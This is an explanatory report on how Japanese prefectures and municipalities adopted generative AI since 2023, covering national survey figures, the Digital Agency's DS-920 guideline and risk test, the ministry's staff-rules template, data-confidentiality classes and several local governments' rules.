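# Generative AI in Japan's local governments and the national guidance behind it

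## How did Japanese local governments take up generative AI, and how many use it now?

Japan has 1,788 local governments, made up of 47 prefectures and the 1,741 cities, towns, villages and Tokyo wards within them. Twenty of the largest cities are "designated cities", which have many of a prefecture's powers. Since April 2023, a growing number of these governments have given their staff generative AI, software that produces text, images or program code on request. The Digital Agency oversees the central government's information systems and wrote its rules on generative AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, or 総務省) advises local governments and surveys their use of AI each year.

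Local officials say they want the technology mainly because they are short of staff. In Tottori, a rural prefecture in western Japan, the authorised staff under the governor fell about 17%, from 3,392 in the late 1990s to 2,801 in April 2024, according to Tottori Prefecture's (鳥取県) *先端技術と民主主義のあり方を考える研究会 報告書* (2024). Chigasaki City (茅ヶ崎市, 2026), citing MIC, told its employees that local governments may have to operate with half of today's staff by 2040. In 2023, a spokesman for Yokosuka, the first Japanese city to adopt ChatGPT, gave the same reason, saying the city wanted to free staff for work that only people can do face to face, according to Fox Business' *Japanese city becomes country's first to use ChatGPT*.

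The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers a user's instruction, or prompt, by choosing likely words. Because it goes by likelihood, the model sometimes produces plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Osaka City (大阪市) warns its staff about these, and also that models lack information more recent than their training data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a partial remedy. The software first searches a chosen set of documents, such as office manuals or assembly minutes, and the model then answers from the passages found.

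### The Yokosuka trial

Yokosuka, a port city south of Tokyo, had about 376,000 people when its mayor asked the city's digital government office on 29 March 2023 whether it could do something with ChatGPT. The office checked that the service was safe, and on 20 April the city opened it to all staff, roughly 4,000 people by The Japan Times' count. Yokosuka City's (横須賀市) *生成 AIを使った行政のアップデートへの挑戦* says the city aimed for its press release to be the first in the country. Wray's (2023) *Japanese city trials ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT drafted the release and staff proofread it.

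Staff accessed the model through LoGo Chat, a workplace messaging tool the city had used since 2020. The city connected the two through OpenAI's API, which lets one program send requests to another, so employees could question a chatbot in an app they already knew. This also kept costs low, because the city paid only OpenAI's usage charges, which were under 10,000 yen for the trial and 551,539 yen for all of fiscal 2023. The city forbade staff to enter confidential or personal information. It also relied on OpenAI's terms, under which text sent through the API is not used for training, and filed an opt-out request.

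Employees used generative AI mostly for small writing tasks, such as drafting and summarising documents, checking spelling, condensing minutes and asking for ideas. A delegation from Suginami, a Tokyo ward, visited in October 2023, and its report (杉並区, 2023) also lists survey questions, spreadsheets for data analysis and paperwork for fire-equipment inspections.

The same report describes the city's two staff surveys during the trial most fully. The first drew 693 replies, about 18% of the staff. Around half of the respondents had used ChatGPT to some extent, and more than 80% thought it would make work more efficient. The second drew 433 replies, or 11% of the staff. More than 80% of these respondents reported better efficiency and nearly 80% wanted to keep using it, but almost half were unhappy with the accuracy of its answers. People who answer a survey about a new tool are more likely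 than their colleagues to have tried it, so the 80% figures are not reliable estimates for the other three thousand staff.

Accuracy problems arose partly because employees used the model as a search engine, which it was bad at. The digital office responded with a newsletter on what to ask and how to ask it. Ōshima (大島, 2026) says in *生成ＡＩ開国の地 横須賀から描くＡＩの未来* that the office wrote it with employees in their forties and fifties in mind.

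The trial's best-known result is an estimated saving of 22,700 hours a year. The city did not measure this total. It multiplied four numbers:

1,913 users × 29.3% using it to write documents × 10 minutes × 243 working days ≈ 22,700 hours

The estimate of 22,700 hours saved per year assumes that about 560 people would each save ten minutes every working day. The number of users and the share writing documents came from the trial, but the ten minutes was a rough figure based on how long documents usually take. At five minutes, the total would be 11,350 hours. Ōta (太田), then head of the digital office, gives 22,700 hours as a minimum in the 2024 slides *横須賀市における生成ＡＩの活用について*, but nothing in the formula makes it a minimum. Averaged over the 3,800 employees with access, the saving is about six hours per person per year.

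Yokosuka formally adopted ChatGPT on 5 June 2023. By the following spring, some 2,300 of the city's 3,800 employees, about 60%, were using it. In July 2026 Ōshima, the office's current head, put the number at about 2,900 of 4,200, or roughly 70%, with little difference between age groups. The city also handled 161 interviews, talks and visits in fiscal 2023, built a chatbot to answer other local governments' questions about the project, and held a two-day training camp in January 2024 for 60 people from around the country.

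### Refusal in Tottori, slower starts in Tokyo and Shiki

On the day Yokosuka's trial began, Tottori's governor, Shinji Hirai, announced that the prefecture had blocked ChatGPT on its office computers. He was less concerned about leaks than about who governs. He said that if machine-generated words became the prefecture's policy and its answers to the assembly, "it means we'll have abandoned democracy" (The Japan News, *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage*, 2023).

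The outright refusal lasted about four months. In June 2023, Tottori's council of local government leaders (鳥取県自治体代表者会議) sent the central government a petition, *国の施策等に関する提案・要望書*. It described a narrower ban, on assembly answers, budgets and important policy, and mentioned plans for limited use. In August the prefecture applied Hirai's argument to specific tasks, in a provisional guideline that let staff use generative AI but kept its output out of policy-setting and decisions.

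Most governments fell somewhere between Yokosuka and Tottori. When Hyogo Prefecture asked its municipalities in spring 2023, some were already experimenting with generative AI and others wanted to see how it developed, according to Hyogo's (兵庫県) *ChatGPT等生成AI活用検討プロジェクトチーム 第１回会議* (2023). Yokohama, a designated city in the same prefecture as Yokosuka, did not start its trial until 22 November 2023. The trial began with about 200 employees, who used generative AI only for internal paperwork and without confidential data, according to Yokohama City's (横浜市) *庁内で「生成 AI の実証利用を開始」します！* (2023).

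The Tokyo Metropolitan Government set up a project team in April 2023, and in June Governor Yuriko Koike told the assembly that all offices would have ChatGPT from August, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The digital services bureau tried it first. On 23 August, Tokyo opened the service to about 50,000 employees, according to *Japan's Prefectural Governments Adopting or Trialing ChatGPT for Work Purposes*, which counted 22 other prefectures running trials at the time.

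Where Yokosuka had put a chatbot in front of everyone, Tokyo asked employees to apply and to take an online course before they could start. They used OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI Service, a Microsoft cloud product. The first guideline, which Tokyo (東京都) summarised in *文章生成AI利活用ガイドライン（概要）*, set four rules:

- enter no personal or otherwise confidential information
- take care over copyright
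- check the basis of every answer yourself
- say so when an answer goes outside the government unedited

In a staff survey that October, Tokyo found some gains in efficiency and quality, but many employees with access to the tool had not used it, partly because they could not think what to use it for. The government compiled a collection of worked examples in January 2024. According to Tokyo's timeline, the government moved to Microsoft Copilot in April and kept the older service for staff who could not get Copilot.

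Shiki, a small city in Saitama Prefecture, took just over a year to go from a first notice to full adoption. Yagi (八木, 2024), in *ＣｈａｔＧＰＴ庁内展開事例*, set out the steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | The digital section tells staff to treat ChatGPT as a reference only, to enter no personal data and not to paste its answers into official documents |
| 7 August 2023 | A trial of two products made for local governments begins |
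| September 2023 to January 2024 | 69 people attend five voluntary study sessions |
| December 2023 | The city collects the results of a staff survey |
| 22 April 2024 | The city adopts a guideline |
| 1 May 2024 | Full use of one of the two products, Jichitai AI zevo, begins |

Shiki's survey is a useful corrective to Yokosuka's. It found that 8.5% of staff used the tool daily and 42% sometimes, while 29.5% had tried it once and 19.5% never. Yet 84% said that it improved efficiency and 98% wanted to use it in future. Liking the idea of the tool was evidently much commoner than using it. (Yagi found writing up the survey tedious and had ChatGPT do it.)

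### The national count

MIC (総務省) has surveyed local governments' adoption of generative AI every year since fiscal 2023. The latest survey, *自治体における生成AI導入状況（令和７年度）* (2026), reports adoption as of 31 October 2025. All 1,788 local governments replied, so its headline figures are a full count. The two earlier surveys, both titled *自治体における生成AI導入状況* (2024 and 2025), report adoption as of 31 December 2023 and 31 December 2024.

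| Share that had adopted generative AI | 31 Dec 2023 | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectures (47) | 51.1% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Designated cities (20) | 40.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Other municipalities (1,721) | 9.4% | 29.9% | 45.6% |

The bottom row represents about 785 municipalities, up from 162 at the end of 2023. The last interval covers only ten months, and smaller municipalities were adopting generative AI at nearly the same monthly rate as in 2024. About 42% more were testing it, planning to adopt it or considering it. The remaining 12% had dropped the idea or never considered it, down from 30% at the end of 2024.

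MIC counts a generative AI service as adopted only if the local government pays for it under a support contract or similar, or uses it as a policy of the whole organisation. It does not count an account used by one employee or a small team, or an AI feature that came bundled with office software and that nobody uses. The count does not measure how many employees use the tool or how often, so Shiki, where half the staff had tried the trial systems once or not at all, counts the same as Yokosuka.

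Small municipalities may lag partly because they lack staff, though this is an inference, since MIC publishes the obstacles for all governments together and not by size. At the end of 2024 the most common obstacle was a lack of people to do the work (549 answers), followed by doubts about accuracy (522), unknown benefits (471) and cost (436). In the same round, the option of making no effort to train or recruit people for generative AI received 1,151 answers. By October 2025 doubts about accuracy ranked first, the lack of people second and fear of leaks third. A shortage of staff is a town hall's best reason to want generative AI, but it also makes the preparation harder. Yokosuka had a digital office to write newsletters and run courses, and Tokyo had a whole bureau, while a town hall without such an office has to do the same work with fewer people.

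Local governments' uses of generative AI have changed little since Yokosuka's trial. In the 2025 survey, the most common use was drafting greetings and speeches for officials (1,292 responses), followed by summarising minutes (1,131), drafting answers for assembly sessions (1,085), emails (1,052) and project proposals (997). These figures count responses, not governments. Only 1,244 governments completed this part of the survey, including some that were still testing or planning. Drafting assembly answers, the use that most troubled Hirai, rose from 145 responses in 2023 to 1,085 in 2025.

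At the end of 2023, the free version of ChatGPT was the service most often in regular use. By October 2025, the top four were all made for local governments: QommonsAI, LoGoAI Assistant, Jichitai AI zevo and a local government edition of exaBase. Microsoft's Copilot was named in 153 answers and Google's Gemini in 74. MIC recorded 1,353 cases without customisation and 390 with it. Most of the 390 used RAG, typically over manuals and assembly minutes.

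In the 2025 survey, zero yen was the most common answer for both introduction costs (705 answers) and yearly running costs (468), but many of these zeros stood for unknown costs. The questionnaire told governments still considering adoption to enter zero if they did not know the cost, and to write "unknown" in the next field. MIC lists 366 governments that did so for introduction costs and 340 for running costs. Subtracting these leaves roughly 340 answers for introduction and 130 for running costs that appear to mean the service was free. These figures are approximate because one government can report several services. MIC also left out AI that came with office software when the government had reported the price of the whole package.

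## What does national guidance ask of local governments, and how binding is it?

The central government's rules on generative AI bind ministries, but local governments receive much the same rules as advice. That advice comes mainly through a template that MIC published in December 2025, two years and eight months after Yokosuka opened ChatGPT to its staff.

### From the ChatGPT agreement to DS-920

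In 2023 the ministries agreed on common terms for using ChatGPT and similar services at work. A ministry had to report its planned uses to the AI Strategy Team, a cross-ministry group of officials, and get the team's consent. *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A*, a restricted government Q&A on these terms that a lawyer's website published in 2024, counted even the translation service DeepL as generative AI, but not software that only outputs numbers or sorts text into preset categories.

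The agreement had reached version 2.1 by March 2025. On 27 May 2025 the government replaced it with DS-920, the Digital Agency's guideline on procuring and using generative AI (*行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン*, 2025). DS-920 moved most decisions from a central team to individual ministries.

Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer (CAIO), normally the head of its digital work or that person's deputy. The CAIO keeps track of every generative AI system in the ministry, writes rules for staff from a Digital Agency template, and arranges training. About once a quarter, the CAIO reports to an advisory board of experts, with the Digital Agency as its secretariat. Ministries must also tell the board about any use likely to be high-risk. The board advises, but the CAIO makes the final decision on how risky a use is.

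Officials who buy a system work from two checklists. The procurement checklist covers what to require of suppliers, including how they handle data, limit false output, protect personal information and respond to failures. The contract checklist covers who owns the inputs and outputs, and what the supplier must do if quality drops. Officials can adjust these requirements to suit the project, so a tool that only searches internal documents may not need a filter for harmful content. The rules are stricter for services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms. Ministries may not normally enter confidential information into these services, and staff need permission to use them even for other work.

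DS-920 also has a reporting system for failures specific to generative AI. Examples in the June 2026 edition include prejudiced output that could cause a public outcry, a hallucination that harms someone who relied on it, and a transcription error that changes the meaning of an important record. The CAIO reports such a case to the advisory board when it happens and again after dealing with it, so that the board can advise other ministries.

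### The risk test

The Digital Agency revised DS-920 on 12 June 2026, after the advisory board had discussed a draft in March, according to the Digital Agency's *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026). The first edition rated a use on four axes. One of them was whether the system stored or learned from confidential or personal data. The revision dropped that axis, though other parts of DS-920 still restrict such data, and kept three questions:

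- Could an error have a grave effect, for instance on people's basic rights, safety or property, or on a company's business?
- Who uses the system: the general public, outsiders able to judge its output, or officials in one or more ministries?
- Does an official judge whether the output is appropriate before anyone uses it?

If an error could have a grave effect, the use is already a candidate for high risk. Otherwise the rating depends on the other two answers. The test gives opposite results for two ordinary office tasks:

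| Question | A greeting that an official edits | An email reply sent automatically, unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Could an error have a grave effect? | No | No |
| Who uses the system? | Staff of one ministry | Staff of one ministry |
| Does an official judge the output? | Yes | No |
| Rating | Low risk | High risk |

The email reply is a worked example in DS-920, and although the greeting is not, its answers are easy to fill in. The first edition mentioned drafted greetings only as a benefit, on the understanding that an official would adjust the text. The two tasks differ only in the human check, and that difference alone puts the email reply in the high-risk group.

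A nominal check may not be enough. The Digital Agency warns against applying the three axes mechanically and suggests considering, for example, whether the official can easily look up the sources behind an answer. A use where an official approves replies but cannot practically verify them is closer to the second column than the first.

A project with a high risk rating can still go ahead. The CAIO sends the board the project's purpose, safeguards and plan for maintaining quality. The stated policy is to support useful higher-risk projects, provided the ministry deals with the risk.

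AI agents test this approach hardest. An agent is software that pursues a goal with some autonomy, for example by searching the web, editing files and running programs in sequence. The first edition of DS-920 covered only AI that generates text and left agents for later. The 2026 revision brings them partly in. The Digital Agency set no detailed procurement or design rules for agents, but since 1 July 2026 they have come under the CAIO, the advisory board and the incident reports. (Most of the other changes took effect on 1 September.)

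The one concrete rule applies to platforms where staff can build their own agents. The ministry must either restrict agents that carry out tasks without anyone judging the output, or require staff to report them before use. The third question of the risk test covers the same issue. More rules may follow. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始* (Akinai 春夏冬, 2026) mentions a proposal that an official should confirm any action that cannot be undone, such as a money transfer.

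### What binds a local government

Ministries must follow DS-920. The Digital Agency hopes that independent administrative agencies, which are public bodies separate from the ministries, will act in line with it. It hopes only that local governments will consult DS-920 "as needed". The 2026 revision left this wording unchanged.

A city that ignores DS-920 therefore breaks none of its rules. Local governments also get less help than ministries, which are the ones served by the advisory board and the Digital Agency's AI advice desk. If a town runs the risk test on an automatic email reply and the result is "high", it has no board to report to.

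The Diet passed the AI Act, Japan's law on promoting the development and use of AI, on 28 May 2025, the day after the government adopted DS-920. Article 5 gives local governments a duty to draw up and carry out their own policies for promoting AI research and use, making the most of the character of their area. This is a legal duty but a loose one, because the article, as quoted by MIC's working group on local government AI in its *自治体におけるAIの利用に関するワーキンググループ 報告書* (2025), sets no standard for what employees may do with a chatbot. The working group concluded that local governments need to keep their use of AI consistent with the national AI plan. But because Article 5 tells local governments to make their own policies, it is an awkward basis for uniform national rules.

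Other laws apply whatever the guidance says, above all the law on personal information.

### Template or common rules?

MIC set up the working group because many local governments had little guidance. At the end of 2024, 647 had rules for using generative AI and 1,004 had neither adopted nor begun writing any. All 1,004 were ordinary municipalities, not prefectures or designated cities. Of the 573 local governments that had already adopted generative AI, 97 had no finished rules.

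The working group had six academics and four local officials, and met six times. In June 2025 it discussed who should write the missing rules. One written opinion was that MIC should offer a template instead of issuing its own guideline, and should make clear that local governments could add to it. Another member accepted the template but wanted to limit the freedom it gave local governments. This member argued that municipalities will have to run more of their administration jointly as the number of local employees falls, so local ideas should operate within a shared framework and the central government should set rules based on standardised data. The minutes, *自治体におけるAIの利用に関するワーキンググループ（第５回）議事概要* (2025), do not name the speakers.

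Both positions start from the shortage of staff. A template costs little, lets Yokosuka move faster than its neighbours, and fits Article 5, but each municipality still has to find someone to adapt and maintain it. If two towns share an AI system but have different rules on what staff may enter, they will probably have to follow the stricter rules or keep their data separate. Common rules would avoid this problem but would slow down the municipalities that are ahead. At the final meeting in July, a member asked the national government to help small municipalities without holding back the more active ones, according to *自治体におけるAIの利用に関するワーキンググループ（第６回） 議事概要* (2025).

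The working group chose the template in its report, published that month. It made respect for local diversity a condition of national support and recommended adding generative AI to MIC's existing guidebook, with model rules attached. It also asked MIC to share anything the ministries' advisory board learned that could help local governments.

The report recommended that local governments, too, make someone clearly responsible for AI. The group expected that any chief AI officer they appointed would usually be the existing chief information officer, who is often a governor, mayor or deputy. Because that person may know little about AI, the group suggested expert assistants, whom several municipalities could share or a prefecture could lend out.

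### What the staff-rules template requires

The June 2022 guidebook did not cover generative AI. In the December 2025 revision, MIC added examples of use, advice on governance and training, and the staff-rules template. MIC adapted the template from the model rules that the Digital Agency had written for ministries under DS-920, and also drew on the rules of local governments that had acted early. Municipalities then adapt the template for their own use.

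MIC's summary, *自治体におけるAI活用・導入ガイドブックの改訂について（概要）*, lists the main requirements for employees:

- complete the training that the digital section specifies before using the system
- understand which tasks and which information the system is for, how accurate it is and what risks it carries
- never enter information learned at work into a generative AI app installed privately on a personal device
- check the output, to a standard that depends on its purpose
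- correct anything unsafe, unfair or biased, including discriminatory language and breaches of copyright
- report incidents such as prejudiced output to the digital section on a set form, and serious ones to the CAIO or an equivalent official

The template's rule on private apps covers anything an employee learns on the job. It is broader than the working group's example, which concerned personal information.

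These requirements apply to employees, and only after their local government has adopted them. MIC promotes the template, but a municipality can change it or choose not to use it. The template predates the June 2026 revision of DS-920, so it lacks that revision's changes, such as the rule on agents that staff build themselves.

The advice to local governments is less strict than the ministries' risk test on one point. The working group wanted a rule that a person always checks AI output, but it allowed an exception. Unless life or safety is at stake, a local government could publish, for example, an unchecked machine translation for foreign residents, with a notice that it came from AI and may contain errors, and correct it when someone points out a mistake. The group reasoned that residents are better off with an imperfect translation than with none. A ministry that did the same would have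 to answer "no" to the third question of the risk test, the answer that made the email reply high-risk. The working group's argument is good for a notice about rubbish collection but much weaker for one about a tax deadline.

### Gennai and its open-source version

The government also offers tools. In a June 2025 plan, the cabinet promised that the Digital Agency would give interested local governments a safe environment for using AI and share the prompts and applications that had worked best.

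The platform behind this promise is Gennai (源内), which the Digital Agency built in-house and opened to its staff in May 2025. It has more than 40 applications, including a chatbot, a translator and tools for researching laws and past answers in the Diet. A trial for about 180,000 officials across all ministries began in May 2026, and about 100,000 of them had access by the end of the month, according to the agency (デジタル庁, 2026).

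Local governments do not have regular access to Gennai. The exception so far came after the Kumamoto earthquake, when the Digital Agency opened part of the platform to affected municipalities, fire services, medical teams and others for 64 days, until 30 September 2026. Akinai reports totals of 148 organisations, 325 accounts and 1,305 uses, or about four uses per account. Some affected municipalities keep their access until the end of the fiscal year.

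Any local government can use, modify and commercialise the part of Gennai that the Digital Agency released as open-source software on 24 April 2026. The agency plans to release a second version in about February 2027, with two environments for running AI agents and tools for managing many organisations on one installation. Neither version includes the language models or the government's collection of documents. To include the documents, the agency would have to settle copyright and keep them up to date. A municipality that installs the software has to provide its own cloud service, model, documents and security, or pay a company to do so.

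*政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), slides the Digital Agency prepared for an MIC study group, lists the remaining obstacles. Local governments have separate networks, security rules and user accounts. If the central government ran the models for them, someone would have to decide who pays for each use. The applications are also a poor fit, since ministries want help with Diet answers while local governments handle welfare, tax, schools and disasters.

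Open-source code is probably the least useful kind of help for the smallest municipalities. A council of national and local officials had already noted in *共通化の対象選定に向けた令和７年度の対象候補の選定及び作業依頼について* (2025) that small local governments often have nobody nearby who can manage the security risks, and that systems they developed individually would be unlikely to repay their cost. The council therefore proposed a shared AI service as a candidate for joint development.

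### The inquiry trial

The first such service, with the working name "local government version of Baibain" (自治体版バイバイン), is for questions that local officials would otherwise put to ministries. An employee asks a question in everyday language, and the system searches and organises laws, white papers, the official gazette and ministry notices. The Digital Agency is also considering adding document summaries. The tool as planned is for research, although the project's title refers to automating inquiries. It may save an employee from having to ask the ministry at all.

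The Digital Agency set out the terms for joining a shared AI service for national and local government in June 2026, in *自治体からの照会事務の自動化などの国・地方AI共通サービスに係る共通化推進方針*. Participants must write their own rules for using the tool, set up a way to check facts, train their staff and normally assign at least one employee to run the system. They must also upload data, such as ordinances, assembly minutes and budgets, for ministries and the other participants to use. The Digital Agency pays for development and, up to a limit, for use of the model. Participants pay for preparing their data and connecting their networks.

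These terms are more binding than anything in the guidance. MIC can only encourage municipalities to adopt staff rules, but the Digital Agency can require rules, fact-checking and training from any municipality that wants to use the service. If the service becomes permanent on similar terms, it could standardise local practice more than the template does.

The Digital Agency called for participants on 20 October 2026. Akinai, in *デジタル庁、自治体から国への照会事務を生成AIで省力化へ* (2026), reports that it wanted 50 to 100 prefectures and municipalities, about 3% to 6% of the total. Applications closed on 13 November, and the trial was to run from 24 November to 10 February 2027. The June plan had envisaged about a year, from October 2026 to September 2027. Eleven weeks, including the New Year holidays, are enough to find out whether the search works and whether employees like it, but too short to cover a full annual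 cycle of budgets, assemblies and legal changes, over which the questions to ministries are likely to vary. Under the June plan, the Digital Agency will publish the results in autumn 2027 and use them to consider whether to offer the service nationwide and who should pay for it.

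## What do local rules let staff enter into an AI system?

Most local rules limit generative AI to information that is already public or soon will be. MIC's security guidance, however, lets staff enter even residents' tax and welfare records into a cloud service if the service and the network meet certain conditions. Only a few dozen local governments have rules that allow this.

### The confidentiality classes

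The conditions for entering information into an AI system depend on how sensitive the information is. MIC grades local government information in its security policy guideline, which is separate from the AI guidebook. MIC (総務省, 2026) set out the current grades in *地方自治体におけるＡＩトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（第１回）*, slides for a study group on AI in local government.

| Class | Example | Conditions for using a public cloud service |
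|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report due for publication | None |
| 2 | Notes on a policy still under discussion | Access controls and protections such as encryption |
| 3C | The planned price for a tender, or personal data in an approval document | The same protections, on a service in the ISMAP register |
| 3B | Residents' data in the tax, health insurance or public assistance system | The same as 3C, normally over a closed network |

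ISMAP is the central government's register of cloud services that have passed a security assessment. A further class, 3A, covers secret documents, which have their own rules. Within class 3, sensitivity decreases from A to C. Ministries use a coarser scale that puts everything from class 2 to class 3B in a single grade, and the Digital Agency allows information of that grade in Gennai.

The class depends partly on where the information is stored. A resident's name and address are class 3B in the tax system but class 3C in an approval document filed in the document management system.

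### Three-layer separation

The office network adds a second constraint. After personal data leaked from the Japan Pension Service in fiscal 2015, MIC asked local governments to divide their networks into three zones, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026) recounts from ministry papers in *自治体のAI、「三層分離」とどう両立*:

- The My Number zone, named after the national identification number, holds resident registration, tax and social security records. In principle it cannot exchange data with the other zones, and staff cannot copy data from its computers to a USB stick.
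- The LGWAN zone holds finance and other office systems, on the closed government network.
- The internet zone is for web browsing and email. Municipalities share a guarded gateway with their prefecture.

In this original arrangement, the α model, ordinary work computers are off the internet, which makes software that runs mostly in the cloud awkward to use. MIC has since added looser models, all of which require extra security. In fiscal 2020 it introduced the β model, which moves work computers to the internet zone, and the β' model, which also moves document management and finance systems there. In October 2024 it added the α' model, which keeps computers in the LGWAN zone but lets them connect directly to specific cloud services, such as web meetings.

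Most municipalities still use the α model. MIC (総務省, 2023) reported in *各検討項目の改定方針* that some wanted to move to β' but that many had given up. Participants in its review blamed the cost. One also said that local governments would obviously hesitate to loosen their security.

Staff on the α model can still use generative AI if a supplier delivers it over LGWAN. Sanyo-Onoda, a city in Yamaguchi Prefecture, developed such an application with a company and began full use in October 2023. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government has also made its own platform, A1, available to municipalities over LGWAN.

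### May a welfare officer have an interview record summarised?

Suppose a welfare officer has interviewed someone applying for public assistance, Japan's last-resort income support, and wants a model to summarise the record.

The officer first has to decide which class the information belongs to. MIC assigns class 3B to personal data in the public assistance system. It is less clear whether 3B covers a recording still on the officer's device, because the definition covers databases, ledgers and "equivalent" information. Treating the recording as 3B is safer, since it is about to become part of the case file.

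The working group's 2025 report explains that, under MIC's security guideline, local governments cannot use any terms-only service, including the free version of ChatGPT, for class 2 information or above. Changing the privacy settings does not lift the ban, because it depends on the type of contract.

A service under a negotiated contract must be in the ISMAP register and have access controls and encryption. MIC's 2025 survey adds that class 3B data should in principle travel over a closed network to an ISMAP service or to the Government Cloud, the state's shared cloud platform. For class 3C data, an internet connection could be enough if the city uses the β' model. The working group also advised checking the whole chain of systems, so a transcription tool that handles a recording before the model does would need the same scrutiny.

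The supplier must not train its models on the record, so the local government has to secure an opt-out. It also needs to know where the servers are. On 3 February 2025 the secretariat of the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek stores data from its AI service in China, under Chinese law. The working group drew from this a general warning that a country's authorities may be able to inspect or seize data on servers located there.

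Article 69 of the law on personal information normally restricts public bodies to using personal data for the purpose for which they hold it, with exceptions such as the person's consent. Writing up an interview in order to decide on assistance probably falls within that purpose. But in June 2023 the regulator told public bodies to enter only the minimum they need, so an officer would find it hard to justify pasting in a family's entire file to summarise one conversation. The regulator also warned that public bodies might break the law if a supplier used the data for anything other than producing the answer, which makes the training opt-out a legal safeguard as well as a technical one. In July 2026 the Diet was considering a bill to widen an exception for statistics so that it covers some AI development, but this would not cover summarising one person's interview, which does not produce statistics.

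The officer could instead mask the record by removing names and other identifying details before entering it into the model. The working group heard from a local government that does this for welfare consultations. Chiba Prefecture and eight of its cities jointly bought a system that masks personal data automatically. An employee then decides whether the text can go to the model.

Masking reduces the harm from a leak, but the privacy law may still cover the masked text. Under the law's "provider standard", data is personal if the body handing it over could easily match it with other information that identifies someone. The welfare office still has the original record, so it may be able to make that match. In a small town, an unusual family history may also identify someone without a name.

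National guidance therefore allows the summary if all these conditions hold. The officer's own local government still has to allow it too.

### Four sets of local rules

Nishiawakura (西粟倉村, 2023), a village in Okayama Prefecture, issued *ChatGPT をはじめとする生成 AI の利用ガイドライン* in August 2023, four months after Yokosuka's trial began. Osaka City (大阪市, 2025), a designated city, had reached version 2.4 of its *大阪市生成AI利用ガイドライン* by December 2025. Chiba Prefecture (千葉県, 2026) adopted version 4.0 of its *生成 AI の利用ガイドライン* in February 2026. Kobe, also a designated city, has an AI ordinance with basic guidelines, which MIC summarised for the study group.

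| | Staff may enter | Forbidden | Needs approval | The welfare record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishiawakura | Class 1 | Class 2 and above, and anything exempt from disclosure | No approval step for choosing a service | No |
| Osaka | Personal data on fewer than 1,000 people, in the city's own system | My Number data, and all use of terms-only services | Other AI services, and AI that answers residents directly | Yes, without My Number data |
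| Chiba | Up to class 3B, depending on the service and user | Any service the prefecture has not designated | Designation of another service | Yes, within the service's operating rules |
| Kobe | Confidential data, in services the mayor has designated as safe | Confidential data in other generative AI | The mayor's designation, after a safety check | Only in a designated service |

The village of Nishiawakura had strict rules about data but let staff choose a web service themselves after comparing accuracy, ease of use and price and reading the terms. It told them not to register with a personal email address, and to record their prompts, purposes and results. It also suggested letting suppliers use harmless data to help develop the technology.

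Osaka, by contrast, controls its service tightly and allows much more data into it. Its system, Oasis, connects the city's internal network to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service by a dedicated line, and the digital office logs every prompt and answer. The city reasoned that the system was secure and that summarising minutes and consultation records would save work, so it also lets staff enter legally sensitive personal data. A limit of 1,000 people applies to a whole task, so staff cannot avoid it by splitting a list into batches. The city excludes My Number data because MIC requires it to be kept on a network completely cut off from outside ones.

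Staff can't rely on the Copilot name to tell what they may enter. Osaka lists Microsoft Copilot among the standard-terms services it bans. Chiba lets employees registered for Microsoft Teams enter information up to class 3B into Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, but limits other employees to class 1. In MIC's survey, local governments reported 89 cases of Copilot on standard terms and 45 under individual or other contracts.

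Both governments have revised their rules often. Osaka's first version dates from March 2024. That June the city added rules for cloud services with built-in AI, and in November it added RAG. Version 2.3, in October 2025, extended the guideline from text to images, video and sound, and to AI built into phones and computers. It also set out how departments can apply to let AI answer residents without an employee checking the answers first. Version 2.4 only updated a supplement for contractors.

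Chiba Prefecture published the first version of its guideline in June 2023. It rewrote the guideline in February 2024 for the launch of its own AI service, then revised it eight days later because Google had renamed Bard as Gemini. It rewrote the guideline again for version 4.0, after it introduced Teams and MIC published its template for staff rules. Osaka has produced seven versions in 21 months and Chiba six in under three years. A town with one or two digital staff would struggle to update its rules that often.

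Kobe went beyond an internal guideline and put its AI rules in an ordinance, which only the city assembly can pass or change. The ordinance requires a risk assessment before the city uses AI. At the study group's first meeting, an official from a city that governs AI by ordinance said that AI needs more careful assessment when it makes decisions affecting residents' rights. MIC's minutes (2026), *地方自治体におけるＡＩトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（第１回） 議事概要*, do not name the speaker, but the description fits Kobe.

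### How many local governments have rules, and what they allow

| Guidelines on generative AI | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 359 | 647 | 853 |
| In preparation | 232 | 137 | 198 |
| None, and not drafting any | 1,197 | 1,004 | 737 |

Many of the 737 had no generative AI to regulate. In the 2025 survey, 81% of local governments that had adopted it had a guideline, which leaves about 160 using it without finished rules. Among those still testing it, only 38% had a guideline.

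MIC also asked the 853 local governments with guidelines what those guidelines let staff enter, and allowed several answers. Of these, 654 reported allowing class 1 information, 293 class 2, 59 class 3C and 49 class 3B. Only about 6% therefore reported allowing class 3B, which covers most welfare case files. "Other" was chosen by 69, and included case-by-case decisions and bans on confidential data. The figures are approximate because about 200 local governments did not select class 1. Some may have ticked only the highest class they allow, and others may have skipped the question.

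Contracts help explain the caution. Local governments reported 741 uses of terms-only services and 616 uses under other contracts, counting trials and planned services. Under MIC's security guideline, staff may enter only class 1 information into terms-only services, regardless of local rules. MIC's published survey results do not break down permitted inputs by contract type, so they cannot show whether any local government allows class 2 information in a terms-only service.

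### How far did national guidance shape these rules?

MIC published the staff-rules template in December 2025, after the survey, so it did not influence the 853 guidelines. MIC drew on early local rules when it wrote the template, and officials from Kobe, Beppu, Kagawa Prefecture and the town of Tawaramoto sat on the working group, according to MIC's (総務省, 2025) *参考資料*.

The early rules still drew partly on the ministry's guidance. Nishiawakura based its guideline on MIC's May 2023 notice about ChatGPT. MIC's older security guidance has had a clearer influence. Chiba uses MIC's classes to set the limit for each service, and Osaka cites MIC's network requirements as the reason for its ban on My Number data.

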